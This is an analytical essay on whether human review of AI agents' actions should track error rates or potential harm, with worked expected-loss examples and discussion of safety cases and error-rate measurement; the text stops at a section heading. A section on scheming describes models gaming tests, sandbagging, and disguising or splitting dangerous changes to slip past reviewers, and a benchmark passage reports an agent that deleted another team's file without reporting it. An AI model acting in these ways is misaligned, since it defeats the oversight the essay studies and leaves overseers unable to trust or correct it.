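# Should human oversight of AI track capability or consequence?

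## What are the two rules, and what do they allocate?

Human oversight of AI means that people check what an AI system does and can stop, correct or undo it. With a chatbot that answers one question at a time, the user does most of this by reading the answer. AI agents are harder to oversee. An agent is an AI model with tools that let it run code, send messages, move money and change records, often for long stretches with nobody watching. Agents can act far more often than people can check, so someone has to decide which actions get human attention. One approach is to check the actions the system is most likely to get wrong, and another is to check those where a mistake would do the most damage.

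Suppose a company's agents take 1,400 actions a day and its staff can review 100 of them. The agents answer customers' questions, edit the code of internal tools, enter supplier invoices from scans, and occasionally change the live customer database. Whichever 100 actions the company chooses to review, the other 1,300 will go ahead without review.

### What the company can vary

The figure of 100 depends on how long reviewers spend on each action. If two reviewers have five hours each, or 600 minutes in total, they can review 100 actions at six minutes each or 200 at three minutes. They could open all 1,400 if they spent about 26 seconds on each, which is long enough to skim a customer reply but much too short to work out what a database change will do.

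The company can also choose when the review happens. A reviewer who sees an action beforehand can stop it, but the agent has to wait. Reviewing afterwards avoids the delay, but the reviewer can then only repair the damage, if repair is possible. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined a sample of nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) by its customers. Of these, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is rough because Claude classified the calls, often with little information about what happened downstream. At that rate, about eleven of the company's 1,400 actions would be irreversible.

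Besides checking an agent before or after it runs, a person can watch it work and interrupt it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes the setting. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced approving each action with watching and interrupting. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues for supervision during the run because the finished output does not reliably reveal an agent's errors, and no test beforehand can cover every sequence of actions that a flexible agent might take.

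*Oversight intensity* means how much human checking an AI's actions get. It covers the share of actions that people review, the time they spend on each one, and whether they review it before or after it happens.

### Why attention runs short

A supervisor can follow one agent in detail, but Foster (2026) points out in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that supervising hundreds becomes a job of deciding which ones to check. Long tasks push people towards supervising many agents, because someone whose agent will be busy for half an hour has good reason to start a second one. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, but turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

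The heaviest users of AI agents are already stretched. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, reports that nearly 29% of the company's own staff had five or more agents running at once at some point in the period studied, and only about 11% never had more than one. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

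These companies build agents, and most organisations do not yet use agents as extensively. Outside OpenAI, about two thirds of Codex users never ran two agents at the same time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises a survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. A firm whose agents run so briefly before someone intervenes may have no allocation problem. It acquires one when it lets them run longer or adds agents faster than reviewers.

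Better tools let people supervise somewhat more work with the same attention. In a controlled study with 16 participants, *ParallelPilot* (2026) tested an interface for supervising several coding agents at once. People finished more tickets, ran more agents and spent less effort keeping track of them, though some felt they knew the code less well. More reviewing does not always help, because a tired reviewer starts to approve things unread. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, therefore treats each request for review as using up some of a reviewer's limited attention. The two rules allocate that attention.

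### The two rules

Number the day's actions from 1 to 1,400 and call any one of them *i*. Each has two quantities attached:

- *p_i* is the probability that the action is wrong, meaning that its overseers would have stopped it had they understood it.
- *L_i* is the worst plausible harm the action would do if it were wrong.

The **error-rate rule** ranks the actions only by the company's estimate of *p_i*, the chance of error, from highest to lowest, and sends reviewers to the top 100. The **consequence rule** does the same but ranks only by *L_i*, the harm.

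Some invented numbers show how much the results can differ. For simplicity, every action of a given type has the same *p_i* and the same *L_i*.

| Type of action | Number per day | *p_i* | *L_i* | Reviews, error-rate rule | Reviews, consequence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a customer's question | 900 | 2% | $200 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit an internal tool's code | 380 | 6% | $2,000 | 0 | 80 |
| Enter a scanned invoice | 100 | 15% | $500 | 100 | 0 |
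| Change the live database | 20 | 0.1% | $5 million | 0 | 20 |

The two lists of 100 have no action in common. Under the error-rate rule, the reviewers spend the whole day on invoices. Under the consequence rule, they review every database change and 80 of the code edits. The company needs some tie-breaker to pick which 80. The reviewers see no customer replies under either rule, although these make up most of what the agents do.

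*p_i* belongs to a particular action and cannot be inferred from a model's average score. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Presumably the second system's errors were easier to predict. A company that knows only its model's average accuracy therefore cannot apply the error-rate rule.

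*L_i* is the worst-case harm from an error, rather than the typical harm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates frequency from severity in a similar way. One of its measures records how often an agent breaks a constraint, such as a ban on destructive operations, and another records how bad the breaches are. The severity measure is an average over breaches, however, so it would understate the severity of a type of action that is usually harmless but occasionally ruinous. The paper leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare catastrophes.

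Either rule can also use a cut-off instead of a ranking. Turan's guard, a program that screens an agent's actions, gives each one a risk score from 0 to 100 and passes everything at or above a chosen level to a human. With a cut-off, the error-rate rule relaxes supervision as models become more reliable. Suppose an upgrade halves every *p_i* in the table. The ranking stays the same, so the same 100 invoices get reviewed. But if the company's policy is to review everything with an error probability of 5% or more, the upgrade reduces the reviews required from 480 a day, far more than the staff could manage, to 100, because the error probability for code edits falls to 3%. A cut-off on harm, at $1,000 say, requires 400 reviews both before and after the upgrade.

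Hardly anyone proposes either rule on its own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors, includes a companion report on managing agents that combines the two. It ties human decisions to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of an action, and it lets developers relax approval requirements once agents have demonstrated reliability. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reserves human review for actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence. That list starts with consequence and ends with the chance of error. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) comes closer to a pure consequence rule, matching the level of oversight to the consequence of a decision and to how far the model drives it. Considering the rules separately lets us ask which part of a mixed proposal a given argument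 supports.

### Two meanings of "capability"

People often ask only whether oversight should track capability, but "capability" has two meanings that lead to opposite policies.

In one sense, a capable model is one that gets things right. The better it does its job, the less supervision it seems to need, and the less people give it. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

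In the other sense, a capable model is one with the power to do damage or to deceive. A model that can find security holes or cover its tracks seems to need more supervision than one that cannot. AI companies use this sense when they write capability thresholds into their safety frameworks. A single upgrade can raise capability in both senses. The new coding model makes half as many mistakes, and it could also break into systems that the old one could not. Under the rule "oversight should track capability", the company would have to check the new model less because it makes fewer mistakes, and more because it could do more damage.

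How much damage an agent can do depends on more than the model. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, separate three things that people conflate when they call an agent "better": how competently it chooses its actions, how many tools and systems it can reach, and how strong the means are of authorising, verifying and reversing what it does. A weak model can have broad credentials. Foster similarly distinguishes what an agent can do from what it has authority to do. The company in the example therefore partly chooses *L_i*. If it removes the database agent's permission to delete records, the worst plausible harm falls without any change to the model.

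The term "error-rate rule" refers only to the first meaning, and even for that meaning "capability" is an imprecise word. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, which they define as consistency from run to run, robustness to small changes and accurate estimates of when failure is likely. A model can therefore rank higher and still fail unexpectedly. The power to do damage mostly affects *L_i*, and so falls mostly under the consequence rule. The power to deceive is harder to place, because it can distort the estimates on which both rules depend.

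### Safety cases, scheming and correlated errors

Whichever rule the company adopts, it may have to defend the choice to a regulator, a customer or its own board. It could do so with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated use. A safety case starts from a main claim, for instance that the database agent is safe to use on customer records, and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support. One of these might be an *inability argument*, which holds that the agent could not cause the harm even if it tried, perhaps because it has no permission to delete anything. Another might be that staff see each change before it runs and stop the bad ones. This second claim depends on the allocation rule, because it is false if the rule keeps the reviewers busy with invoices.

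A model is *scheming* when it pursues aims its overseers would reject and hides this from them. Scheming makes any allocation rule less reliable because the rule's inputs come from watching the model. The company estimates *p_i* from tests and past reviews, and a scheming model would behave well in both. It might do so through *evaluation awareness*, the ability to tell that it is being tested, or it might use *sandbagging*, deliberately performing below its ability so that its overseers underrate what it can do. The consequence rule is also vulnerable because ranking a database change by harm requires knowing what the change does, which may depend on the agent's own description. A scheming agent could describe a dangerous change as routine, or split it into steps that each look trivial.

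Nobody yet has dependable tests that still work when a model recognises them, and the Singapore Consensus treats developing them as a research priority. Its companion report on agents recommends relaxing approvals for agents that have proved reliable. That report covers agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, but expressly excludes agents that work as their engineers built them and pursue misaligned goals. Its advice to let agents earn autonomy therefore doesn't address a scheming model, which could behave reliably in order to gain that autonomy.

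*Correlated errors* are errors that tend to occur together, whether across copies of a model, across different models, or in both a model and its reviewer. They can occur without bad intent. Both rules score each action separately, so the scores don't reflect whether errors will occur together. Suppose each of the 380 code edits has a 6% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the company can expect about 23 bad edits on an ordinary day. If all the edits come from copies of one model that share a misunderstanding, then in the extreme case nothing goes wrong on 94 days out of 100 and all 380 edits are wrong on the other six. Every *p_i* is 6% in both cases. One bad edit can cost at most $2,000, but 380 on the same day could cost $760,000, a figure that doesn't appear in the table. Adding a second AI model to screen the edits helps only to the extent that it doesn't share the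 misunderstanding, and the same is true of a human reviewer who learned the code from the agent's own explanations.

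## Which rule would be right if error rates and harms were known?

If the company knew the true chance of error and the true harm for every action, it could calculate how much loss each review prevents, and then how far each rule falls short of the best possible use of its reviewers. Assume that errors are independent, that reviewers never block a good action, and that every error of a given type does the same harm, so that the worst plausible harm *L* is also the average harm.

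### What one review is worth

Without review, an action costs the company *L* with probability *p*. Its *expected loss*, the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do, is *p* × *L*. A reviewer reduces this, though not to zero, because reviewers miss some errors. Let *d* be the *catch rate*, the share of bad actions that a reviewer stops when shown them, and let *c* be the cost of a review in staff time and delay. With review, a bad action still gets through with probability *p* × (1 − *d*), so the expected cost is *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* + *c*. Reviewing is the cheaper option when

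*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

The left-hand side is the loss that a review prevents on average. If a database change has a 0.5% chance of being wrong and would do $50,000 of harm if it were, its expected loss is $250. If reviewers catch 80% of bad changes, a review reduces that expected loss by $200, so the company should review the change if doing so costs less than $200.

As models become more reliable, *p* falls and each review is worth less, so the formula supports relaxing supervision to a degree that depends on the harm. If a review costs $30, the company can stop reviewing these database changes once their error rate falls below 0.075%. For an action that could cost $5 million, the rate would have to fall below 0.00075%.

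*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) gives a more general version of the same condition for AI systems that can pass a case to an expert or buy advice on it. A source of advice is worth consulting exactly when it is expected to reduce loss by more than its fee.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) splits the expected loss from an automated decision into three factors: the probability that the system fails, the probability that a failure leads to harm at the given level of automation, and the average severity of the harm. They prove that if every faulty decision that takes effect does harm, the second factor equals the probability that a faulty decision takes effect. That probability is 1 for an unreviewed action and 1 − *d* for a reviewed one.

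Srivastava and Sah give the example of a lender that handles 1,000 credit applications a month, with a failure in 3% of them and an average harm of $50,000 per failure. The expected loss is $1,275,000 a month when 85% of failures take effect, and $225,000 when reviewers catch 85% of failures. The review costs $100,000 and prevents $1,050,000 of loss. Srivastava and Sah made up these numbers for illustration, so they aren't evidence that real reviewers catch 85% of failures.

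They also apply the formula to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after installing faulty software. By treating that loss as the expected loss, they infer that the installation had a 98% chance of failing. The inference doesn't work, because an installation with a 1% chance of failing would have cost just as much on the day it failed. Srivastava and Sah do acknowledge that heavy automation may have discouraged careful testing. If so, cutting human involvement can raise *p*, and a formula that treats *p* as fixed will understate the value of oversight.

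### Choosing 100 actions

If the company can review exactly 100 actions and each review costs the same, *c* no longer affects the choice. The total loss prevented is the sum of *p* × *L* × *d* over the reviewed actions, so the company should rank all actions by that product and review the top 100. If reviewers are equally good at catching every type of error, *d* doesn't affect the ranking either, and the company can rank actions by expected loss, *p* × *L*.

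The idea goes back to research on character recognition in the 1950s, when C. K. Chow asked when a machine should reject a character instead of guessing what it is. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, summarise the answer as rejecting whenever the chance of error exceeds a threshold set by the relative costs of errors and rejections. If an error costs $10 and a rejection $1, the machine should reject any character it has more than a 10% chance of misreading. This is the error-rate rule with a cut-off, and it is optimal here because every misreading costs the same.

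*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the form of Chow's rule that allows some errors to do more harm than others. The system should hand a case over when the expected loss from deciding it exceeds the loss from handing it over, or *p* × *L* > *c*. This is the condition above with a catch rate of 100%.

Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019) report in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* that Chow's 1957 paper derived the best rule both for a fixed cost per rejection and for a fixed maximum share of cases the machine may reject. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, then worked out the general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. Franc and colleagues proved that the fixed-cost and fixed-share versions lead to the same kind of strategy: order the cases by expected loss, hand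 over those above a cut-off, and if necessary choose at random among cases exactly at the cut-off. A company limited to 100 reviews a day and a company that pays for each review should therefore rank cases in the same order and differ only in how far down the list they review.

With a fixed budget, the company does not have to weigh the burden of a review against the harm of an error, which can be difficult when the two are measured in different units. It still has to compare the harms with one another.

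*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye and Lyu, 2026) divides a budget of human labels, used to improve estimates, among tasks for which an AI provides cheap but unreliable predictions. When the difficulty of each task is known, the best division depends on that difficulty, the task's importance and the cost of a label. The paper's method, which has to learn the difficulties as it goes, matched the accuracy of an even split with up to 22.7% fewer labels in one comparison and 4.5% fewer in another.

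### A worked example

Suppose a second company also has 1,400 agent actions and 100 reviews a day. Its reviewers catch 80% of bad actions of every type. "Infrastructure" here means the servers and networks that everything else runs on.

| Type of action | Number per day | *p* | *L* | Expected loss per action | Loss prevented per review | Loss prevented by 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
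| Send an email | 1,000 | 5% | $100 | $5 | $4 | $400 |
| Edit code | 200 | 1% | $2,000 | $20 | $16 | $1,600 |
| Change a database | 100 | 0.5% | $50,000 | $250 | $200 | $20,000 |
| Change infrastructure | 100 | 0.001% | $5 million | $50 | $40 | $4,000 |

With no review, the company would lose $39,000 a day on average. The error-rate rule sends all 100 reviews to emails and prevents $400 of that loss. The consequence rule sends them to infrastructure and prevents $4,000. Ranking by expected loss sends them to database changes and prevents $20,000. The first two rules miss database changes entirely because emails are more likely to go wrong and infrastructure errors would do more harm.

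The consequence rule sometimes makes the same selections as ranking by expected loss. At the first company, both select all 20 changes to the live database and 80 code edits. Harms there ranged from $200 to $5 million, while the chance of error ranged only from 0.1% to 15%, so the ranking depended mostly on harm. At the second company, an infrastructure change could do 100 times as much harm as a database change but is 500 times less likely to go wrong, so its expected loss is lower.

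The table also shows when to pay for more reviewers. Once the staff have covered the database changes, the next-best use of their time is reviewing infrastructure, which is worth $40 a review. If extra reviews cost $30 each, the company should buy another 100.

### How far the inputs can be off

The choice between database changes and infrastructure changes depends on the estimated frequency of infrastructure errors, which are very rare. The two types tie when *p* × $5 million = $250, where *p* is the chance of error in an infrastructure change, so the break-even rate is 0.005%. If the true rate is higher than that, or more than five times the company's estimate of 0.001%, infrastructure is the best choice and the consequence rule was right. With 100 infrastructure changes a day, an error would occur about every 1,000 days at the estimated rate and about every 200 days at the break-even rate,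 so telling the two rates apart takes a great deal of testing.

A company that is unsure of *p* can still use expected loss by averaging over the possible values. Suppose it assigns a 95% chance that *p* is 0.001% and a 5% chance that it is a hundred times higher. The average is then about 0.006%, which is enough to put infrastructure first. Uncertainty about a very small *p* tends to raise the priority of high-harm actions, because the true rate could be far above the estimate but can't be far below it.

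*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. The paper proposes a separate cut-off for each class of case and reports better results on remote-sensing images. The company could similarly set a lower cut-off for infrastructure than for emails if it trusts the infrastructure estimate less.

The catch rate, *d*, can also change the ranking. If reviewers catch fewer than 16% of bad database changes because the effects are hard to see, infrastructure becomes the better choice. The catch rate can also vary. Turan's simulated reviewer, for example, catches less as the day's reviews accumulate.

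Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested a ranking that accounts for such differences. They score an AI-written answer by multiplying its chance of being wrong by how fixable the error is and by its impact, then dividing by the cost of review. They built 720 answers, half of them wrong, from public datasets of financial questions and scientific claims, and allowed 144 reviews. Ranking by chance of error alone found almost as many wrong answers as the full score, but the evidence clearly showed how to correct only about 43 of them, compared with about 102 of those found using the full score.

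The full score also left more serious errors unreviewed, because these were often the hardest to fix. This is a bigger problem when a reviewer only has to stop a bad action than when they have to repair an answer. The experiment is also quite artificial. Park and colleagues planted the errors, set the fixability scores by hand and used no human reviewers, and the advantage disappeared when they raised the inputs to those scores by 0.2.

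Reviews may also take different amounts of time. Suppose a database change takes 30 minutes to review, an infrastructure change takes five, and the staff have 600 minutes. Infrastructure reviews now prevent $8 of loss per minute and database reviews about $6.67. If the company ranks reviews by loss prevented per minute and works strictly down the list, it reviews all 100 infrastructure changes and three database changes, which prevents $4,600 of loss and leaves ten minutes unused. Dropping four infrastructure changes makes room for a fourth database change and prevents $4,640. Finding the best combination is a knapsack problem, and ranking by value per minute gives only an approximate answer.

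### When stakes are low

The error-rate rule is optimal when every error does the same harm and reviewers catch all types equally well. Ranking by *p* then gives the same order as ranking by *p* × *L* × *d*. A company whose agents only answered routine emails would come close to meeting these conditions. By the same reasoning, the consequence rule is optimal when every action is equally likely to be wrong.

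Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), a post about training AI systems to act as people want, describes low-stakes situations, where a small number of decisions can never matter much and rare disasters are therefore not a concern. People then care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. When conditions change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses add up to much. This works only if the system can't quickly corrupt its own training or seize control.

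Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can change the outcome, *k* the number of decisions that pass before training catches up, and *T* the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a perfectly aligned system, within a constant multiple of ρ × *k* × √*T*. Because √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the limit on the average shortfall per decision shrinks as *T* grows. With 100 times as many decisions, it is a tenth as large. Such bounds have been proved for convex learning problems, a simple class. For neural networks, Christiano relies on an informal argument.

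ρ × *k* is the damage the system could do before retraining, and the bound is useful only if this is small compared with the total value at stake. If the second company corrected its email agent every day, the agent could do at most $100,000 of damage between corrections, even if all 1,000 emails were wrong. With weekly corrections, it could do up to $700,000. A single infrastructure change could cost $5 million before the company had any errors to learn from.

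For low-stakes work, the company can review actions after they run and use the errors it finds to improve the model. Reviewing where errors are most common will find the most errors, which is a good argument for the error-rate rule. Christiano's post is about training, however, and does not discuss which actions people should check. He also warns that individually unimportant decisions can together do great harm if people don't understand what the AI is doing.

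### When one error is too many

Christiano divides the alignment problem roughly into a low-stakes part and handling catastrophes. In a high-stakes setting, a single decision can do unacceptable damage before anyone can retrain the system, so good average performance is not enough. The second company's agents get 99.999% of infrastructure changes right but still have about a 30% chance of making a $5 million error within a year.

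Expected loss can handle such cases if someone can estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers how to do this for a red team, a group that searches for inputs on which a system misbehaves. A team that found no catastrophic input may still have had a small probability of finding one, and the task is to estimate that probability.

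Without a usable estimate of *p*, the company could use *minimax* reasoning, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. (Writers who count gains instead of losses call it *maximin*.) If the company assumes the worst about each action and sets *p* to 1, a review prevents *L* × *d* of loss. With equal catch rates, the ranking then depends only on harm, which is the consequence rule.

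The argument works only if the company is pessimistic about its agents but not about its reviewers. If it also assumed that the reviewers would miss every error, no review would be worth doing. Ordinary uncertainty about *p* is not enough to support the argument either. If every estimate of *p* might be ten times too low, multiplying them all by ten would not change the ranking.

Some writers on AI defend worst-case reasoning. An article in Lawfare argues that regulators may be justified in choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome when a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe that they cannot fully quantify, and it gives AI as a prime example of such a technology. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* defends the approach for a different reason, that an AI may be optimising against its overseers, as a scheming model would.

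The standard objection is that minimax ignores likelihood. The economist Harsanyi (1975) made it in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, against the philosopher John Rawls's use of maximin in a theory of justice. Harsanyi imagines a New Yorker who must choose between a tedious, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires the New York job, however unlikely a crash is, and would likewise forbid ever crossing a street.

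The consequence rule has the same defect. If only one infrastructure change in a billion went wrong, 100 reviews of such changes would prevent 40 cents of loss a day. The rule would still rank those reviews above database reviews that prevent $20,000. Harsanyi accepted that maximin sometimes gives sensible advice, but argued that this happens only where maximising expected utility gives nearly the same result, as it does at the first company.

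In *Maximin*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being, but lists conditions under which it is attractive. One is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, though ordinary cost-benefit analysis may then lead to the same choice. Another is Knightian uncertainty, where people can describe the possible outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities.

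Complete ignorance of that kind is a hard condition to meet. Even the Lawfare argument requires judging that the risk is nontrivial, which is a rough estimate of probability. To decide whether infrastructure changes or database changes should get the 100 reviews, the second company only needs to know whether the error rate for infrastructure changes is above or below 0.005%.

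## How well can an AI system's error rate be measured?

The error-rate rule and a ranking by expected loss both need an estimate of *p*, the chance that an action is wrong. If the model is honest but fallible, it never makes mistakes on purpose and it behaves the same way in tests as it does at work, which a scheming model might not. Estimating *p* is then a statistical problem, and people in some fields have solved it well enough to save a great deal of human work.

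### Medical images

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) in Swedish screening. In a randomised trial of 105,934 women, half had this standard double reading. For the other half, an AI system gave each scan a risk score. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, scans with low or intermediate scores went to one radiologist and those with high scores went to two. The radiologists also used the AI to help them look for cancers.

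This is close to the error-rate rule. If "no cancer" is the default answer for every woman, the score estimates the chance that the default is wrong, and the second reader checks the scans where that chance is highest. The error here, a missed cancer, is similarly serious from one scan to the next, so the rule loses little by ignoring differences in harm.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the interim results for the first 80,033 women. Radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under double reading, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. The medical news site ecancer reported in January 2026 that AI cut reading workload in the trial by 44%.

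Cancers that screening fails to detect are often diagnosed later, and those diagnosed before the next round or within two years are called interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. That difference could easily be chance, but the trial only had to show that screening with AI was no more than 20% worse, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who had no cancer.

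The trial tested the triage and the detection support together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Every scan also had at least one human reader, so the trial supports reducing human review of low-risk cases but not ending it. The researchers could use two years of follow-up to find out which answers were wrong, whereas a company whose agent enters an invoice incorrectly may never find out.

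Raghu, Blumer and colleagues made the general argument for this kind of triage earlier, in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019). They studied photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. Doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and an algorithm about 4%. Dividing the images between the doctors and the algorithm reduced the error rate to about 3.5%, although a comparison of averages would favour giving the algorithm everything. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images, so doctors could skip those and several could look at each of the harder ones.

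To divide the images, Raghu and colleagues trained two small neural networks. One predicted where the algorithm would be wrong, and the other predicted where doctors would disagree, as a stand-in for human error. They then ranked the images by the difference between the two predictions. This is better than ranking by the algorithm's error alone, because giving an image to a doctor doesn't help if the doctor is just as likely to misread it.

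*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* also tests triage with the true error rates in place of the predicted ones. The researchers could calculate the true rates for doctors because many doctors had graded each test image, and a group had then discussed it and agreed on an answer. Triage did significantly better with the true rates than with the predicted ones. The researchers conclude that better predictions of error might improve results more than further small gains in the algorithm's accuracy.

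### Rare errors

AI systems that read mammograms and eye photographs make enough errors for their error rates to be measured. But many actions by AI agents go wrong so rarely that a company may have no errors from which to estimate a rate.

Suppose the company checks *n* actions and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p* and errors are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time. When *p* is small, taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* × *p* ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

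| Error rate to rule out | Clean actions needed | Time at 100 actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | Under a day |
| 1% | 300 | 3 days |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 30 days |
| 0.005% | 60,000 | 600 days |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | About 8 years |

The second company's choice between reviewing infrastructure changes and reviewing database changes depended on the 0.005% row. Even if the company's estimate of 0.001% is correct, there is a 45% chance of at least one error in 60,000 changes, and a single error raises the number required to about 95,000. Someone also has to check every change and recognise the bad ones. If the checkers notice only 80% of errors, the company needs 75,000 clean changes instead of 60,000.

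The checking also takes up all of the review capacity. If a company reviews 100 infrastructure changes a day for 600 days to find out whether it can stop reviewing them, it is following the consequence rule during that whole period.

Software engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered programs such as aircraft controls, for which a typical target is one failure in a billion hours. By the same 3/*n* formula, showing this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years. Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical testing cannot establish reliability at this level. They also rejected relying on several separately written programs, because showing that the programs fail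 independently would take just as much testing.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They found that if someone with no prior opinion about a program's failure rate watches it run for some time without failing, they should expect about a 50% chance that it will run for the same length of time again without failing. So after 60,000 clean infrastructure changes, the company should expect about a 50% chance that the next 60,000 will also be clean. The chance of a clean day tomorrow is about 99.8%, but the company has little basis for confidence about the next decade.

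A stronger conclusion requires evidence beyond test results. Littlewood and Strigini point out that anyone who believes in an extremely low failure rate after a feasible amount of testing must have largely believed in it beforehand. With conventional software, some of that prior belief can come from inspecting the design or proving parts of the program correct. Engineers can't inspect a neural network's design in the same way, so a company that runs AI agents has less evidence to add to its test results.

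A company could test faster by building a copy of its servers and having agents make thousands of practice changes overnight. This is worth doing because it could expose common faults before they do harm. But 60,000 practice changes without an error bound the error rate for practice changes. The bound applies to real changes only if the copy includes whatever makes real changes go wrong. The copy could lack an undocumented dependency, for example, because nobody knew to include it.

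### One model, many error rates

Published results for a company's model cannot easily replace this testing. Two leading models from November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, illustrate why.

The research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on it, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied. Epoch also tested six models, including these two, on tasks from its own office. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. Fable 5.2 came closer than GPT-6.2 Astra, averaging 82% compared with 65%.

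The order reverses on another measure. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example, in which an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report. That counts as an error because the agent's overseers would have stopped it.

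The two models score the same on the index, Fable 5.2 does better at Epoch's office work, and GPT-6.2 Astra cheats less. None of these figures measures the chance that either model will get a particular invoice wrong. Gray Swan's average covers 25 scenarios, and a company whose work resembles the worst of them would see much more cheating than the average.

Results also vary by field. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 but lost to it on software engineering by 164 to 167. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have the same weakness. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks it first on a separate benchmark of 206 professional tasks but calls it bad at software engineering. Its overall rank would therefore be a poor guide for a company choosing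 a model to write code.

The benchmarks vary in quality. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in one round of reviews Epoch verified one benchmark, judged three flawed, and lacked enough information to judge four others.

Even with a good test, the error rate depends on what counts as one error. In the October round described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models' work satisfied an average of 65% of the items on a checklist, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of it if an employee had submitted it. The error rate was therefore 35% by checklist item and 100% by task. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* uses the stricter unit, counting a freelance project as a success only if a client would accept the whole job. Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, succeeded on 15.8%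 of the projects.

A company deciding what to review should measure the error rate per item that its reviewers approve or block. If a reviewer approves or blocks a whole database change, then *p* is the chance that the change contains something bad enough to block it.

### When the work or the model changes

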